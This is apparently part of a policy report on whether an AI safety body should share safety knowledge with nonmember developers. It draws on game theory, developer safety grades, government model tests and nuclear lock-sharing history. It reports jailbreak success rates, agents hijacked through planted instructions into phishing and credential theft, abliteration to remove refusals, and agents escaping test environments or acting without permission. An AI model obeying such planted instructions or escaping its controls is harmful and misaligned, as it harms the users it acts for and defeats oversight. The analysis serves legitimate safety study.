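The model covers a single year and assumes that developers decide at once. In practice, the harm from withholding starts immediately, while firms may take years to join. If still only four of the ten have joined in the first year of exclusion, total harm that year is 76, which is 18 more than under open sharing. If eight have joined by the second year, total harm is 6 lower each year from then on than under open sharing, so it takes three years to offset the extra harm from the first.

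Members may also leave. Nordhaus (2021) noted in *Dynamic climate clubs* that early models of climate clubs covered only one period. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) modeled coalitions over time in *Long Coalition Leads to Shrink?* and found that coalitions that start large tend to shrink as temperatures rise, because members are tempted to free-ride.

The model also leaves out harm caused by existing members, and counting it would probably strengthen the case for exclusion. Existing members learn from the reports each new member sends in, so they learn less if openness discourages reporting. If each of the six existing members then causes one extra unit of harm, that adds another 6 units to the harm from openness. But outsiders that receive warnings may send useful information back, which they have little reason to do if the body shuts them out.

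The model's ten developers are identical, but real ones would differ. One large developer with a very capable AI system might account for most of the harm, and whether it joins would then matter far more than whether seven or eight of the others do. Exclusion may also mostly attract developers that are already careful, so the duties would change their behaviour less. Tol, Lise and van der Zwaan (2000) pointed out in *Technology Diffusion and the Stability of Climate Coalitions* that a country indifferent to climate change is equally indifferent to carbon-saving technology. Similarly, a developer that doesn't care about safety won't join to get safety knowledge. But such a developer might also ignore any warnings it got, in which case withholding them does less damage than the model implies.

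### Whether members would carry out the threat

So far the model has assumed that a body which threatens to withhold its knowledge will do so. Suppose that the ten developers doubt it, and only four join. The body can now carry out its threat, for a total harm of 76, or back down and inform the other six, for a total of 58. Even if the threat works and eight join, informing the last two would cut total harm from 52 to 46. Once the developers have decided whether to join, withholding can't recruit any of them and only adds harm. A developer that expects the body to back down can stay out and wait for the warnings.

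Tol and colleagues found the same difficulty with clean technology. They modelled a coalition that threatens to cut off any country that leaves, and called this "a real threat, but not a credible one." Carrying it out would hurt the country that left, but it could also hurt the coalition, because that country can withhold its own technology in return and may cut its emissions less. The threat was also weak in their simulations. A small country lost about a thousandth as much from being cut off as it gained by free-riding, or about a thirtieth in the ordinary case most favourable to the threat. Adding unrealistically large side benefits, such as cleaner air, narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

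Buchner, Carraro and colleagues (2002), in *Back to Kyoto?*, applied the idea to the United States' 2001 withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries. They asked whether Europe, Japan and Russia could bring the United States back by threatening to exclude it from joint research. If the United States believed the threat, and enough of the benefits of the research stayed inside the group, all four would gain from a deal covering both emissions and research, and the United States would have no reason to leave it.

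The threat is only credible, though, if Europe, Japan and Russia would be better off carrying it out than doing research with an America that ignored its emissions target. Buchner and colleagues checked this under six assumptions about how much of the benefit stayed inside the group. Over the period to 2050, Europe never preferred to carry out the threat, so there was no case in which all three did. Over the period to 2010, all three preferred it in two of the six cases. The results change erratically with the assumption, so the individual cases don't deserve much weight. But the general explanation, that the three had more to lose from missing American research than from American emissions, is plausible.

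A small AI laboratory is in a weaker position than the United States was, because it has less knowledge to withhold in return. Tol and colleagues likewise found that a threat is more believable when the target is small compared with the coalition. But a small country emits little, whereas a small laboratory with a capable model could do a lot of damage.

The threat to withhold safety information is less believable the more the resulting damage would hit members themselves, because that is the part they can be relied on to care about. Among nuclear operators, for example, the threat is weak because an accident anywhere would hurt every member. The threat is most believable when the damage would fall mostly on the public, who have no say in whether members share the information.

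A body can make its threat of exclusion more believable by not leaving the decision to its members. Tol and colleagues concluded that exclusion would have to be automatic. A database that requires a member's password comes close, because nobody has to decide each day to keep a particular developer out. The body can also argue that helping one holdout would encourage others to wait for help, which gives it a reason to keep refusing even when refusal has drawbacks.

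Neither approach works well for an urgent warning. With the pathogen jailbreak, any one of the six firms could end the exclusion by emailing the seventh.

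## What open-weight and other outside developers would gain

That email would do no good if the seventh company already knew about the jailbreak, didn't care, or could no longer change a model that people had downloaded. The arithmetic above combined these factors into one quantity, the fall in an outsider's expected harm from h0 to h1 when it gets the members' knowledge without joining.

People who want safety knowledge to go to every developer believe this fall is large. As noted earlier, a second developer can use a safety technique without making the first worse off, and one developer's failure can hurt everyone. They add that the world's safety may depend mainly on its least careful developer. If so, a body that wants to reduce risk should share its knowledge first with the developers that know the least, and a members-only rule does nearly the opposite.

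The argument also assumes that outside developers lack the knowledge now and would use it once they had it. Each assumption is true of some companies and false of others.

### The weakest link

With the radio station, only the total mattered, so it made no difference whether a dollar came from Bob or Sally. Some public goods work differently. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described several such cases in a 1983 article. In a short correction two years later, Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), he wrote the weakest-link rule as

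X = min xi

Here xi is person i's contribution, and X is the amount of the public good that everyone gets. For example, four farms might share a sea wall, with each farm maintaining its own stretch. If the stretches are 5, 4, 4 and 2 metres high, any flood above 2 metres ruins all four farms. Adding a metre to the lowest stretch would make all four farms safer, but adding it to the highest would make no difference.

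The ten-developer example added up everyone's harm. Suppose instead that the world's harm equals that of its most harmful developer, with the same invented figures of 10 for an uninformed outsider, 7 for an informed one and 4 for a member. If anyone stays out, the world's harm is 7 under open sharing and 10 under exclusion. If all ten join, it is 4. Recruiting eight of the ten through exclusion, which counted as a success in the earlier example, now leaves the harm at 10. If some developers would always stay out under open sharing, exclusion is worth trying only when it has a better than even chance of bringing in all ten.

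AI risk probably lies somewhere between the two rules. Suppose nine developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a tenth has a 20% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 27%. Halving the tenth developer's risk lowers that to about 18%, compared with about 23.5% for halving the risk at all nine others. In this example, the weakest link is the best place to spend effort, although the other developers also contribute to the total risk.

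In that example, all disasters are equally bad. In practice, a careless developer with a weak model may be less dangerous than a fairly careful one with a very strong model. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, a Frontier Model Forum member with full access to what the other members share. So the weakest link may well be a member, and outsiders are not necessarily the least careful developers.

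Hirshleifer's theory also predicts that free riding should be rarest under the weakest-link rule, because a farmer with a 2-metre stretch can't rely on his neighbour's 4 metres when the water comes in over his own. It should be most common under the best-shot rule, where only the largest contribution counts and everyone else can wait for it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play these games in the laboratory, with players moving in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the prediction.

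The two rules apply to different parts of AI safety. A developer's care with its own models is like the height of its stretch of wall. Research is closer to best-shot, because one laboratory's discovery can serve all the others. Supporters of exclusion therefore have good reason to worry about free riding on research. But once somebody has made a discovery, it needs to reach the less careful developers, and exclusion keeps it from some of them.

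### Sharing safety without sharing capability

A developer that revealed everything about its models would also help its competitors build stronger ones. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considered different kinds of openness separately. If every developer has the same algorithms and source code, only computing power and data set them apart, so more of them will be close to the front. The leader then can't stop for six months to build and test a control system, or accept a safety measure that makes its system much slower, without losing its lead. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may speed up the race.

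Openness about safety techniques, by contrast, "seems unambiguously good" to Bostrom, at least if it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. That condition matters a great deal for dual-use knowledge, but it is usually easy to meet for a defence against a particular jailbreak or a report of an agent that ignored its instructions.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) covers the same problem in more detail. Its authors came from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and two Chinese universities, among other institutions. The paper lists safety work that a developer can separate fairly cleanly from capability, including tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms. It also lists work that tends to improve capability as well, including making systems more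 reliable and using AI to help supervise AI.

They also applied Hirshleifer's rules to AI. Under the weakest-link rule, basic safety skills and monitoring should exist wherever anyone develops or deploys AI. They compared this with disease surveillance, which must cover every country because an outbreak can start anywhere. For breakthroughs such as formal verification (mathematically proving that a system behaves as intended), they recommended concentrating resources and then distributing the result worldwide.

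A low chance of an AI disaster is a public good, but Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that the technical standards and other tools that help produce it may be excludable. Calling AI safety a public good therefore doesn't show that anyone has to share the methods. That depends on how much good the methods would do if other developers used them.

Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge other problems. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems may feel less responsible for it. Poorer countries may fear that safety requirements will slow their development. And companies that have to share their safety advances while paying for them alone may do less safety research, which is a large part of the case for exclusion. The paper ends with research questions and recommends no particular policy.

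### How the outside developers score

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of developers. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas and came from public documents, test results, news reports and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew about. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

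| Developer | Forum member | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
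| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The four members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top four places. They averaged 2.07, against 0.64 for the five nonmembers. Three of the nonmembers, xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France), failed overall, so the gap isn't simply between America and China.

The grades don't show that outsiders lack what members know, because firms that took safety more seriously to begin with may have been more willing to found or join a safety body. The index also depends heavily on what companies disclose, and the Future of Life Institute admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. All three failing companies and Alibaba Cloud ignored its survey, but Z.ai answered.

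The "current harms" column is a useful check because it relies more on safety test results and recorded incidents than on published policies. The neat split disappears in this column, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta. Meta's record on child safety lowered its grade, while one reviewer called Alibaba's test performance "stronger than expected".

Many of the failings in the index also have nothing to do with withheld information. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no published safety framework, the document in which a company says which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anyone can read Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework and copy its structure, so a lack of access to members' information is unlikely to be why a company hasn't written one.

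### What government testers found

Tests of a model don't depend on what its company chooses to say. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has conducted several such tests on Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents read while working for someone else. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these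 instructions than agents built on the American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The agency has a stake in these results. The Trump administration's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary responded to the report by saying that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Still, a gap between 94% and 8% is hard to attribute to framing. The American group also included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so CAISI wasn't simply comparing open models with closed ones.

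The gap matters beyond China because downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Emails from strangers might cause the many agents running on these models to act against their owners.

But the attack was a common one, known outside the Forum, which weakens the claim that DeepSeek lacked knowledge. DeepSeek could have tried it on its own model before release and seen the same result as CAISI. Perhaps it didn't know how to fix the problem, in which case a member's advice would have helped, or perhaps it didn't think the problem was worth fixing.

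A later test was more encouraging. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, about level overall with a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. The testers tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks and kept the best ones for each task, but none succeeded. They also gave the model 30 plainly malicious hacking requests. It refused most of them, and adding a public jailbreak often made its answers less detailed.

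The model did worse when the danger was less obvious. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks, without framing them as malicious, and it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

CAISI tested the models' resistance to hijacking with public attacks and with an automated system that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models in the test, but not as long as the American closed models. This is what one would expect if Z.ai had trained its model against published attacks but lacked the experience that the American companies don't publish. If so, Z.ai used the safety knowledge it could get and would have gained from the rest.

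That reading is plausible but unproven. Z.ai reported no safeguard or agent-security results of its own, so outsiders can only guess at its training methods. The automated test covered only one type of task and one route of attack. Z.ai may also have made the model more robust using methods it developed itself.

### Missing knowledge, missing staff and missing will

A developer can be unsafe because it doesn't know what to do, because it can't afford to do it, or because it doesn't want to. Shared knowledge directly solves only the first problem, though it can help with the second.

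xAI looks mostly like a case of missing will. The expert reviewers for the index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI has adopted one published practice, a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But no procedure connects crossing a threshold with a decision about whether to release the model, which the reviewers said made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Anyone looking for proof that outsiders copy published safety methods can count xAI, but it copied the form and left out the part that would cost it something. Legal deadlines in Europe and several American states may also have had more to do with it than a wish to learn.

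The reviewers judge that Mistral's leaders play down the most serious risks and sometimes dismiss them. More information might change their minds, and a frank account of a near miss would probably do more than a new safety method would. A better technique for testing biological risk wouldn't achieve much if nobody at Mistral takes the risk seriously enough to run the test.

DeepSeek is harder to assess because it discloses so little. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are better candidates for help. Both have dedicated safety teams, according to the index, and the reviewers credited Z.ai with some safety research that it has built into its products. They criticized both companies' plans for very advanced AI, which amounted to waiting for instructions from the Chinese government. Such a company may act on a practical warning about its current model but do nothing about a danger that its regulator hasn't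 mentioned.

Some open-weight developers can afford to test their own models. Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, but its market value was $65 billion by July 2026, so it can hire people to do the testing. Many smaller developers can't, and for them shared knowledge can partly replace staff. A ready-made set of biology questions with a scoring guide could save a small team months of work, and that team probably couldn't write good questions without an expert.

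None of the nine companies, members included, had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model in the index. Such a trial compares what people can do with and without a model's help, for example in planning a biological attack. The members therefore have no results from such trials on those models to withhold.

This complicates the advice to send safety knowledge first to the developers that have the least, because they may also be the least likely to use it. Excluding a developer that ignores warnings does little damage and doesn't get it to join. Exclusion mainly harms developers that would have acted on a warning but couldn't or wouldn't join to get it, and everyone those developers put at risk.

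### Why some safeguards don't survive a download

Open-weight developers face a further problem, because many of the best safeguards work only while the developer is running the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can check every request before the model processes it and every answer before the user sees it. Anthropic does this with constitutional classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers. The company can also close the account of someone who keeps asking about pathogens, and when someone finds a new jailbreak, it can block it for all its users at once.

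Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any of these checks. The developer could publish a screening model alongside it, and an honest business might use that, but a person trying to make a weapon would leave it out. Users can also retrain the model on examples in which it obeys harmful requests, or use abliteration, which finds and removes the internal pattern that produces refusals. CAISI warns that safeguards on any open-weight model can fail this way. Its testers only typed prompts, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

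Part of the difference in the biology comparison may come from filters around the American models rather than from better training. CAISI tested those models with their filters switched on, as the public gets them, but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. An open-weight developer that learned everything about those filters still couldn't attach them to copies on other people's computers.

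If the seventh company in the pathogen case publishes its weights, a warning does less good than it would for a company with a hosted model. The company can repair the version on its own website and make its next release more resistant, but it can't repair or recall the copies already in circulation. The warning would have to arrive before the release to prevent the harm fully.

Other kinds of knowledge, such as how to make a model resist hijacking, carry over well to open-weight models. Users have little reason to remove this protection because they are the victims of hijacking. A business that downloads a model to handle its email, for example, wants to keep the model's protection against malicious emails. GLM-5.2's results suggest that an open-weight developer can build much of this protection into the model, so the members' knowledge of hijacking should be nearly as useful to it as to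 anyone else.

Knowing how to test a model before release may be even more useful to an open-weight developer than to a closed one. If Anthropic misses a dangerous capability, it can add a filter later or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer can't recall weights that others have already downloaded. With the biological and cyber test sets that the Forum's members have built together, it could check for dangerous capabilities before deciding whether to release the model.

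### Filtering the training data

The most promising safeguard for open-weight models is to keep them from learning dangerous information in the first place. Users can train a model to stop refusing requests, but if it never learned the information, they have to supply it themselves.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For some of the models, they first removed text related to biological threats from the training data. They flagged documents with a blocklist of suspicious terms, then used a classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

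The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and performed as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The researchers then attacked them by training them for up to 10,000 more steps on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods that developers apply after training.

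An important weakness was that a filtered model could still use dangerous information that somebody gave it, for example through a search tool. So filtering mostly protects against a person who hopes the model will supply the knowledge, and much less against one who has found the right papers and wants help understanding them. The models were also small, and a much larger one might be able to work out more of the missing information from the harmless text that remained.

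Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking. A model can be a good general assistant without learning how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but it is hard to see how one could be an excellent programmer without learning how programs fail. Filtering therefore wouldn't have been an easy way to stop GLM-5.2 from writing attacks on software.

Because the study is public, an open-weight developer can copy the general method without becoming a member. It might still want a more experienced company to explain which topics a good filter should cover, which harmless documents a crude blocklist removes by mistake, and how to check that the filter worked. It would need these details before training begins. Withholding them for a year could leave a safety gap in every model the developer trains that year, and the gap would last as long as people kept copies of those models.

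### What outsiders know that members don't

Members can also learn from outsiders, who make discoveries of their own. *Deep Ignorance* came largely from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute, neither of which is a member of the Forum. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, the test containing the software-attack tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused. The Forum's first membership criterion would exclude research groups like these even if they wanted to join.

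Bostrom suggested two reasons why outsiders might be especially useful for safety. People get more objective feedback about whether their system works than about whether it is safe, so they can fool themselves more easily about the second, and an outsider's view helps more with safety. And since everyone benefits from safety, people with no commercial interest in the system may be relatively more willing to work on safety than on making the system more powerful. He added that the opposite could be true of an unusually altruistic and careful group, whose focus on safety might weaken if less conscientious people took part. A safety body has little reason to see itself as such a group, given the C+ that its best-scoring member received.

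Open-weight models also make some of this outside work possible. CAISI could download DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models and run them on its own machines, and a university with enough computing power could do the same. An outside researcher can study how refusals work inside GLM-5.2 but not inside Anthropic's closed models. Some of the findings will also apply to closed models.

Outside developers also have accidents that members could learn from. The index records an incident in which an Alibaba system took actions without permission, and the reviewers thought Alibaba had dealt with it properly. The Forum's members, several of which have had agents break out of test environments, would presumably like to know what went wrong and how Alibaba noticed. They may get a public summary, but engineers share the details with each other directly, and Alibaba's engineers have little reason to share them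 with companies that wouldn't do the same.

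## Giving safety technology to rival states

In the early 1960s, around the time they came close to nuclear war over Cuba, the United States told the Soviet Union how to put locks on nuclear weapons. No treaty required the Soviets to give anything in return. If a government could share safety technology with an enemy, competing AI developers seem to have little excuse for keeping warnings from one another.

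But the same government later kept similar technology from China and Pakistan, though it had good reasons to want their weapons to be safe too. *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines this difference through four cases in which the United States could have helped another nuclear power secure its weapons.

### Why a country would want its enemy to have locks

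A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. The soldiers who look after the weapon don't have the code until their superiors send it, so neither they nor a thief can use the weapon without authorization. Early PALs were fairly simple combination locks. Later ones are built deep into the warhead's electronics and can disable the weapon after several wrong guesses.

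The United States first wanted permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, for its own arsenal. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured NATO bases with members of Congress and saw American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the American nuclear weapons in Europe.

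A lock on a Soviet weapon also protected Americans. If a Soviet officer had launched a missile without orders, it would have done as much damage as one launched on orders, and the United States might have retaliated before anyone could explain the mistake. The lock did little to help the Soviets attack deliberately, so they gained hardly anything from it except safety.

### The four cases

| Recipient | Years | Technology | Trust between engineers | Outcome |
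|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Simple | Little, but little needed | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Too little | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Too little | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Built up over years | Shared |

The Soviet Union was the easiest rival to share information with. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks, known as permissive action links (PALs), in a public speech. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

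That was no longer true by the time China asked about PALs in the 1990s. American officials feared that a useful explanation would reveal too much about how their own warheads worked, so they refused.

Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that extremists might get hold of one. They still decided against sharing permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. According to *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, one reason was that Pakistan might respond to better control by keeping its weapons readier to fire, which could increase the total risk. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Pakistanis thought an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. They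 accepted helicopters, night-vision goggles and training for their guards instead.

Scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together in Russia for years on warhead safety and on storing and monitoring nuclear material. They agreed in advance on what they could discuss, and mostly shared procedures and general techniques rather than particular designs. Some had known each other since the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union ran the Joint Verification Experiment to develop ways of checking compliance with limits on nuclear tests.

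Ding concludes that transferring safety technology takes more than a government's willingness to help. A competent engineer can design a simple warhead lock after hearing that one exists and roughly how it works. Installing a complex device such as a modern permissive action link (PAL) also requires tacit knowledge, because the engineer has to understand how the rest of the warhead works.

Sharing safety knowledge with a rival state puts both sides at risk. The helper may reveal more about its weapons than it meant to, and the recipient may expose a weakness or accept a sabotaged part. Trust between the engineers matters because they have to decide during a conversation what they can safely say.

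### Agnew and Feaver

Agnew, who later became director of Los Alamos, thought that any country that acquired nuclear weapons should get help keeping control of them, because everyone else is safer if those weapons have locks. The political scientist Peter Feaver worried that such help would condone acquiring them. A government still deciding whether to build a bomb would see that countries that had gone ahead got technical assistance.

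Feaver and supporters of exclusion both consider withholding safety technology to influence somebody's decision, although he wanted to keep countries out of a club and they want to bring developers into one. Both accept more danger from those who have already made the wrong choice, in the hope that others will choose better.

PALs seem badly suited to that purpose. A government that builds a bomb spends heavily and often faces sanctions, so having to design its own locks is unlikely to change its mind. But everyone within range of its missiles has a strong interest in whether the locks work. In the ten-developer model, exclusion works best with knowledge that is worth a lot to the recipient but has little effect on other people's safety, and PALs are nearly the opposite.

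Feaver has a better case if the concern is status. Open American help, whatever its practical value, might have signalled that the world now accepted Pakistan as a nuclear power. A government can avoid much of this by helping quietly, as the United States did with the equipment for Pakistan's guards. An AI safety body can avoid it even more easily, because it can warn a nonmember company about a flaw without certifying anything about the company.

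Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, takes a view closer to Agnew's. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he credits collaboration with the United States for helping China develop a modern nuclear regulator and protect its nuclear materials better. After the Soviet Union stopped helping China's weapons programme in the late 1950s, China tested a fission bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. Hecker thinks it probably wouldn't have done so well if it had kept relying on the Soviets.

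Hecker spent much of his career in the American weapons complex and has long favoured such cooperation, so he isn't a neutral judge. The Soviets withdrew help with building weapons, not with making them safe. But if losing that help didn't stop China, it's hard to see how refusing to discuss locks would have.

### How much four cases can show

Ding's theory fits all four cases, but so do some other theories. Both times the United States shared technology, it did so with Moscow, whose arsenal was by far the greatest threat to it. China and Pakistan had much smaller arsenals. Perhaps the United States made more effort where an accident would have hurt it most.

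The outcome in the Pakistani case is hard to attribute to a single cause. The fear of higher readiness might have been enough to prevent a deal even if the engineers had trusted one another fully. Some American officials also thought that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade a deal, since the treaty doesn't recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state.

Trust is also hard to separate from politics, because weapons engineers from rival countries can only get to know one another if their governments let them meet. The trust between American and Russian scientists resulted partly from earlier decisions to cooperate. American and Chinese weapons laboratories held exchanges from 1994 until 1999, the year a congressional committee accused China of stealing nuclear secrets.

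China fits the theory poorly for another reason. Hecker describes a Chinese scientific delegation's visit to Los Alamos in 1978. The next year, at a dinner in Washington, Agnew chatted with a physicist he knew as K.C. Wang, unaware that Wang had led the experimental work on China's bomb. Agnew later became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. He brought home rocks for colleagues who wanted to know how the ground there carried the shock of an explosion, which shows why a host might be nervous about such visits.

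So some Chinese and American weapons scientists had known one another for a decade before Ding's Chinese case begins, and the United States still didn't share PALs. Ding could reply that a few visits are no substitute for years of joint work. That's reasonable, but the theory then has to specify beforehand how much contact is enough. Otherwise, any failure to cooperate can be explained as a lack of trust.

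Ding's reconstruction of how each decision came about therefore matters more than the number of cases. RAND, drawing on the same history, says that circumstances tended to favour sharing with China and Pakistan, but that the lack of earlier engagement hindered it. If so, arsenal size can't be the whole explanation. Still, Russia is the only one of the four cases in which complex technology was successfully transferred. The evidence that a simple idea can reach a bitter rival is therefore stronger than the evidence that transferring a complex one requires trust.

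### What AI developers could describe, and what they would have to teach

Some AI safety knowledge, like the nuclear weapons lock of 1962, is useful even when shared only as a brief description. A developer can say in a paragraph that a certain jailbreak works, or that its agents got out of a test environment through a certain gap, and another company's engineers can work out the rest. The developer could send such a warning even to a Chinese company that has had no contact with the Frontier Model Forum.

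Other knowledge, such as how to monitor agents well, is more like a modern permissive action link (PAL), because engineers who taught it to a rival might have to explain a lot about their own models. A rival can learn some of it by hiring people who already know it, but a safety body can't convey it in an email.

American and Chinese AI researchers have more contact than weapons designers ever had. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017 China has supplied more co-authors for American AI safety research than any other country, although most of that research has no foreign co-authors. These ties are largely academic. If Ding is right, the engineers who build and secure the most capable models also need to know one another, and academic papers are poor evidence that they do.

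RAND similarly recommends that the United States start talking to Chinese safety experts now, even without an ambitious goal, because a later emergency may require cooperation between people who already know each other. Americans have an interest in such talks because testers found weak safeguards on DeepSeek's models.

But RAND also worries about making China's AI more powerful, and gives three ways in which safety work could do so:

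- A safety method may directly serve other purposes. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, to teach good behaviour, but it can equally teach Communist Party ideology.
- Someone may turn a safety tool to another use. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could become training material for cyberattacks.
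- Research may produce unexpected insights. Studies of how models work internally have in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would particularly help Chinese developers that can't buy enough advanced chips.

RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. As in the Pakistani readiness problem, a Chinese system made more reliable by safety technology might end up in military equipment sooner, while still being unreliable enough to start a crisis.

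It recommends favouring nontechnical subjects, such as risk management, incident reporting and agreement on which dangerous capabilities should cause alarm. The United States might also learn from China, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

This advice is cautious, but whether information is technical seems to be the wrong test. The PAL was a technical device, and sharing it with the Soviets was safe because the idea was simple and revealed little else. A warning about one flaw in a Chinese company's model is also technical, and usually does little to help the company build a stronger one. A better test would be what else the recipient could do with each piece of information.

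RAND considers the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most of the same things anyway, and replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. That may be right about capabilities, but if a few months matter that much, then going a few months without an important safety measure matters too.

### Which areas carry the least risk

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of cooperation. Joint safety research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help a rival catch up. It could expose other national secrets, for instance if two countries studied how AI might attack their power grids. It could also give a hostile partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

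They then applied these risks to four areas of technical work.

| Area | What rivals might work on | Some of the main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors could learn about hardware and security, and a partner could insert a backdoor |
| Protocols | Common safety frameworks and definitions of an AI incident | States could bend the standards to suit themselves |
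| Infrastructure | Shared computing power and research software | A partner could use it to build stronger systems, or tamper with it |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of what models can do | Methods that bring out a model's best performance can also improve it, and some tests involve secrets |

They don't think countries should avoid any of the four areas, but they judge verification and protocols to be the least difficult. An inspection can be limited in scope. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, lets countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Partners can also make backdoors harder to hide by developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

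The paper doesn't try to measure the benefits of cooperating in each area. Protocols are low-risk largely because they record what all the parties already know, so agreeing on them gives a rival little new safety knowledge, though it may persuade the rival to use what it has. Verification mostly helps countries check one another's promises, and confirming how a developer trained a model doesn't make the model harder to jailbreak.

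Incident reports are an exception. Bucknall and colleagues classify incident standards as protocols, but once two countries agree on what to report, the reports themselves can contain new information. Like the PAL speech, they can be short and useful without a joint laboratory.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China are now trying something like this. In 2024 they held a dialogue on AI in Geneva and agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

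The US and China went further in Washington that September. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the two sides would discuss AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round of talks in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

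The White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel. It also didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as the Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted.

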